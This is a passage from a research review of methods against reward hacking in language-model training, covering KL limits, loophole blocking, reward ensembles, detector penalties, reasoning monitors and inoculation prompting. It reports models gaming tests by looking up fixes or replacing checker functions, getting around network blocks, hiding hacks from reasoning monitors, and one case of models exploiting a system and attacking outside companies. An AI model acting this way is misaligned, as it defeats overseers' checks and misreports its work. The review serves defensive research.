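Worst-case training improved on the base policy in every setting but beat ORPO only in the pandemic and glucose simulations. In those two, ORPO did almost as well once the network that estimates visit frequencies had more training. Most of the gain in true reward therefore seems to come from measuring distance more accurately. The extra training raised the total training time for glucose from about 7 hours to 37.

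The comparison also favours ORPO in one respect, because its penalty strength was chosen to give the best true reward. Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case reward, which does not require the true reward.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This version scored −9.90 in the pandemic simulation, better than every other method compared, and −675 in traffic. It also outputs the weights of the worst-case reward, so a designer can see which features leave the policy most vulnerable. It depends on knowing the right features, and its worst-case performance dropped when the evaluation included features absent from the proxy.

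Choosing r badly can undo the benefit. In the tomato world, worst-case training reached true rewards between 6.65 and 8.24 with r from 0.2 to 0.6. With r at 0.1, or at 0.7 and above, it ended between 0.13 and 1.02, far below the base policy's 5.96. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low r to excessive caution. But a policy identical to the base policy would have scored 5.96, so errors in training or in the distance estimates probably contributed.

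### What a tight limit costs

A limit on how far the policy may move restricts exploits and improvements equally. Raising the probability of either an exploit or a correct solution from 1% to 50% takes 1.61 nats of KL divergence, so a limit that prevents one increase also prevents the other.

The limit is more useful when the base policy already does the task fairly often. With a limit of 0.3 nats, a behaviour that starts at 1% can reach about 16%, while one that starts at 20% can reach about 55%. If correct work starts at 20% and the exploit at 1%, correct work can improve substantially before the exploit can dominate. If both start at 1%, the limit restricts them equally.

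The guarantee in Laidlaw and colleagues has the same weakness. It covers only policies whose actions in each state are ones the base policy sometimes takes there, so it cannot support an improvement that requires a new action. Even when no new action is needed, they prove that for any correlation below 1 there are environments where a policy could improve both rewards, but no policy can raise the bound above zero. Training on the bound alone would then give no reason to move away from the base policy. The stopping rule from the geometric account of training also gives up some possible improvement.

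The right limit depends on how much the designer knows about the proxy. For learned reward models, Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues allow a weaker penalty when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward, but estimating that correlation requires some measurements of the true reward.

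A poor base policy also makes the guarantee less valuable. Doing no worse than a base policy that solves 1% of tasks is worth almost nothing. The base policies in the simulations were reasonable starting points. The traffic policy imitated a standard model of human driving, the glucose policy imitated a controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and the pandemic policy imitated a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies.

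Supervised fine-tuning can improve a weak base policy before developers apply the limit. But if the fine-tuning examples contain exploits, as in the number-puzzle experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, the policy starts out more likely to use them, and the same limit then allows them to become more common.

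## Changing the reward, the checker or the instructions during training

Developers who know something about an exploit can target it more selectively than they could by limiting the policy's distance from the base policy. In the two-strategy model, an exploit becomes more common as long as its expected reward is higher than that of doing the task honestly. Closing the loophole makes the exploit pass less often, and penalising flagged outputs reduces the reward for passing. An instruction that permits the exploit changes neither, so its benefit must come from its effect on what else the policy learns.

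### Closing the loophole

Developers often train coding agents on bugs from past versions of public software projects. The fix already exists in a later version, so an agent can pass the tests by looking it up. Even finished models often do this. Rogero cites a June 2026 review by Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of such bugs. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from known solutions the model had retrieved.

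The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an attempt to close this loophole. Before training, the team removed the project's link to its online copy and the labels that lead to later versions. This was enough at first, but as the model became more capable, it found other routes to the fix, such as reconnecting its copy of the project to GitHub, where the original is hosted. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a tool for network access, and told the agent which action was forbidden. It left other network access open because agents need it to install software and read documentation.

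The team then inspected runs by hand and concluded that the block had effectively eliminated reward hacking. With the block in place, the average run grew from 50 to 130 turns during training. This is consistent with the model working out fixes instead of looking them up, although runs can get longer for other reasons. The team also plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified with and without the block, but those curves can't show how the block affected real bug fixing, because looked-up fixes count as successes in the run without it.

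For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers similarly deleted all project history after the version with the bug, told the model not to retrieve existing solutions, and added examples of good conduct at an earlier stage of training.

Developers can block only the loopholes that someone has thought of. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of three loopholes, hacking moved to the third. Rogero describes a much more serious case from 2026, in which OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months during training. OpenAI revoked their access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models found a new way to use the same system to communicate, and soon after, they began attacking outside companies.

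### Why one checker is not enough

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team argues that a checker for coding agents needs to run at scale, be faithful to what the user wants, and be hard to exploit. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges cover more, but a policy can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful to what users want and hard to exploit, but they are too slow for training. The team therefore combines several checkers and revises them as the policy improves.

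The team claims that sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking, citing Skalse and colleagues. The cited theorem does not show this, because it does not cover the path that training takes.

The practical results are more persuasive. For websites, the team compared judging from code and screenshots with an interactive judge, which opens the page in a browser, clicks through it and scores what happens. Under the non-interactive judging, the model wrote longer and longer code, which raised its score. Under the interactive judge, test scores were higher, and code length stayed stable because extra code adds little to a score based on how the page behaves.

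The team also had an AI agent check each bug-fixing task for unclear instructions and for tests that did not match them. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved. Training without the faulty tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of the benchmark, and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same. The two-strategy model suggests that removing tasks no honest attempt can pass should also slow the spread of an exploit, because only the exploit can earn reward on them. The team compared only task scores, so it did not test this.

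### Combining reward models

A learned reward model has no single loophole to close, but several reward models may not all make the same mistake. An ensemble combines their scores, either by averaging them or more conservatively. In worst-case optimisation, an output's score is the lowest that any member gives it. In uncertainty-weighted optimisation, it is the average minus a multiple of the variance between members. Here are invented scores for three outputs, with a multiple of 0.1:

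| Output | Members' scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Bad answer that one member overrates | 0.6, 1.0, 5.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Bad answer that all members overrate | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Averaging ranks the second answer above the good one, but both conservative rules correct this. No rule catches the third answer, because the members give it similar scores.

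Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules against a gold reward model. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, they saw no overoptimisation with either conservative rule, but plain averaging did overoptimise when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced the decline in gold reward but needed a small KL penalty to stop it completely. Final gold reward was always at least as high as with a single reward model, though the ensembles required extra computing.

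Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They found that optimising a policy for one reward model often failed to raise its score from another trained on the same data, so models trained on the same data can make different errors. Ensembles of reward models helped, especially when the members had been pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. Pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member had similar errors.

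The arithmetic of averaging shows why. Suppose part of each member's error is shared and the rest is independent. With k members, the variance of the average error is

shared variance + (independent variance / k).

Suppose true reward has a variance of 1 and each ensemble member's error also has a variance of 1, half of it shared. Using three members then reduces the error variance to 0.67. Under the formula for independent noise given earlier, 60% of an apparent gain is real with three members, compared with 50% with one and at most 67% with infinitely many. Shared errors are also often systematic rather than random, such as a consistent preference for length, and a policy can learn to exploit them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the resulting policy converges to the one that suits the biased average.

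Later work has built ensembles that need fewer computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three separate reward models with one network that has three small output layers. This design also reduced the fall in gold reward during reinforcement learning. The experiment stopped at three members because Coste and colleagues had found no gain from four or five. Members that share most of a network presumably also share more errors, so this design may reduce the differences that make an ensemble useful.

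### Penalising or discarding flagged outputs

If a detector can recognise an exploit, training can subtract a penalty from the output's reward or exclude the output from the update, which is called screening. The clearest comparison comes from an intervention benchmark published in December 2025. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems and tested it on 113 others. Each prompt named the function that would check the solution, but did not mention that the model could replace this function by writing its own version.

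Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without an intervention, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. On test problems, these trained models hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of answers they solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway. An exact-reward control, trained on the same problems with the loophole closed, hacked about 0% of the time. The researchers ran each condition three times.

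#### With a perfect detector

The researchers first used the real tests to identify every exploit. The penalty reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method also solved significantly more test problems than the control. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that the control may have learned habits related to hacking even though those habits earned no reward.

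Screening did not remove all the hacking because the detector flagged only wrong answers that passed the check. A correct answer that also replaced the checking function kept its full reward, so the policy replaced the function more and more often.

#### With an imperfect detector

The researchers then reversed some of the perfect detector's judgements to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%. They also tried an AI judge and a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

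With the 90% detector, penalised models hacked 15% of the time on average, because one of the three runs had learned the exploit. The rewards explain how this can happen. A correct answer earned 3 points, proper formatting earned 0.5 and the penalty was 3. An exploit therefore earned 0.5 if the detector caught it and 3.5 if not, which averages

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

If honest attempts succeed with probability s, they average 0.5 + 3s. The exploit therefore still pays better on any problem that honest attempts solve less than 10% of the time. If q is the share of exploits that the detector catches, the penalty needs to be larger than

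3(1 − s)/q,

leaving aside honest answers flagged by mistake. For problems the model can't solve at all, this is 3.33 at 90% detection and 4.29 at 70%. A larger penalty has its own cost, since it also falls more heavily on honest answers that the detector wrongly flags.

Unlike a penalty, screening cannot reverse the exploit's reward advantage. An exploit that the detector misses still earns full reward, and one that it catches is not penalised. A good detector therefore slows the exploit's spread but does not train the policy away from it. In the benchmark, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run.

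However, at the same detector accuracy, screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). Wrongly penalising an answer trains the model to avoid good code, whereas discarding it only wastes data. With both methods, task success fell as the detector became less accurate. Screening can also discard too much. In one run, it removed more than half of the outputs, and the few remaining exploits then had a large influence on each update.

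A detector's overall accuracy did not reliably predict how much hacking remained. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but the model did not learn to hack in any of the three runs that used it for penalties, which was better than with the 90% detector. The AI judge was accurate only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits. Penalties based on the judge gave some protection but clearly lowered task success, and two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in hacking. Each condition had only three runs, so one run can change the ranking.

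#### Monitoring in larger training runs

The Qwen Team used penalties when it trained its Qwen-Turbo model to fix bugs. Although the team had already removed known leaks, attempts that retrieved a ready-made solution passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests or the scoring program passed less often than average. Tampering may still have helped, since the model may have tampered mostly on harder tasks.

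A monitor checked each attempt's commands, network access and edits for suspicious patterns, and the team penalised matches. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked through new attempts for exploits to add to the list. *The Verification Horizon* reports these averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
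| Pass, not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Pass, flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

With the monitor, total passes fell by almost 8 percentage points, but unflagged passes rose by 20 points. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test score would have judged the monitored model worse. Without the monitor, unflagged passes had fallen sharply late in training while total passes stayed high.

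These figures depend on the monitor, which both set the penalties and counted the hacks. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to avoid detection rather than stop hacking. The unmonitored model may also have been able to fix some of the bugs whose solutions it looked up. The table is therefore better evidence of a change in how the models passed than of a change in skill.

Wu and Tang instead used patterns in the model's internal activity to adjust how strongly training reinforced each output. Their better version, which multiplied by the adjustment, cut the hack rate from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. Success on programming problems rose from 11.5% to 20.1% in the 4B model and from 14.0% to 24.5% in the 8B model. A version that added the adjustment reduced the hack rates much less, to 47.9% and 44.0%.

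### Penalising the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can read it for signs of hacking. If the reasoning mentions a shortcut, developers may want to penalise that too. Google examined a small training run, separate from its production models, in which such reasoning was penalised.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

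If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the language in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though hacking increased.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scorer, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, although this compares only two small runs. Reasoning can also be a poor guide to hacking without such a penalty. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports models that wrote exploits into their code and hid them or described them as something else in their reasoning, even though nothing in training rewarded concealment.

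### Permitting the exploit in the instructions

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, telling four models in the training prompt not to hack delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it in any of them. The exploit still earned reward, so the models gradually learned to disobey.

In inoculation prompting, developers permit or even request the exploit in the training prompt, then remove that instruction before using the model. Because the exploit counts as following instructions during training, reinforcing it need not also teach the model to deceive or disobey. According to Rogero, researchers still poorly understand why the method works.

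The inoculation prompt leaves the exploit's reward unchanged and makes the model more likely to try it, so there is no reason to expect less hacking during training. The hope is that less misbehaviour will spread to other situations. In Anthropic's coding environments, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation substantially reduced wider misalignment.

Removing the prompt may not stop the hacking itself. In the December 2025 benchmark, some inoculated models rarely hacked without the prompt, while others hacked almost all the time. The most protective prompt described the loophole and gave passing the tests as the model's only aim, but it also reduced task success the most.

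#### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without a system prompt, the model mostly behaved well, but it gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one fine-tuned to write secure code.

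Even an instruction with the opposite meaning can bring the behaviour back. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When a question used the same format as those answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time without inoculation, while seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. The rate was close to 100% when the researchers restored the prompt, and it was also substantial when they told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only under very similar wording.

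These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers from another model. To get closer to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. When they later restored the prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

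Later results suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the cue. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers in 721 under a harmless cue, which agrees with the low rate originally reported for that model and data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it produces internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity of wording did. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompts contained an invented word. Every cue with that word increased misalignment, and prompts that negated it often did too.

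These studies of cues all measure misaligned answers rather than hack rates, so they don't show how often an inoculated coding model would return to an exploit in ordinary use. They do show that good behaviour on standard tests is weak evidence that inoculation has removed a behaviour.

### Effects and requirements

These results come from different models and tasks, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

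| Intervention | Effect on hack rate | Effect on task success | What developers must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking looked-up solutions | Effectively eliminated, judging by manual inspection | No clean comparison | The routes to the solution |
| Ensemble of reward models | Not measured directly; less overoptimisation | Gold reward at least as high as with one reward model | Nothing about the exploit, but members must make different errors |
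| Penalty with a perfect detector | 79% to about 0% | Above the exact-reward control | Which outputs are exploits |
| Screening with a perfect detector | 79% to 0.9% | Above the exact-reward control | Which outputs are exploits |
| Penalty with a 90% accurate detector | 79% to 15%, with one of three runs hacking | Lower than with a perfect detector | How to recognise most exploits, and how large a penalty to set |
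| Penalty from an updated monitor | Flagged passes from 28.6% to 0.6% | Unflagged passes from 40.2% to 60.5% | Suspicious patterns, with new ones added during training |
| Adjusted reinforcement (Qwen3-4B) | 79.0% to 18.1% | 11.5% to 20.1% | How hacking appears in the model's internal activity |
| Penalty on written reasoning | Signs of hacking up 26%; unmentioned share from 11.2% to 36.4% | Not reported | How hacking appears in the reasoning |
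| Inoculation prompting | No reduction expected in training; varies widely afterwards | Lowest with the most protective prompt | What behaviour to permit; describing the exact loophole gave the most protection |
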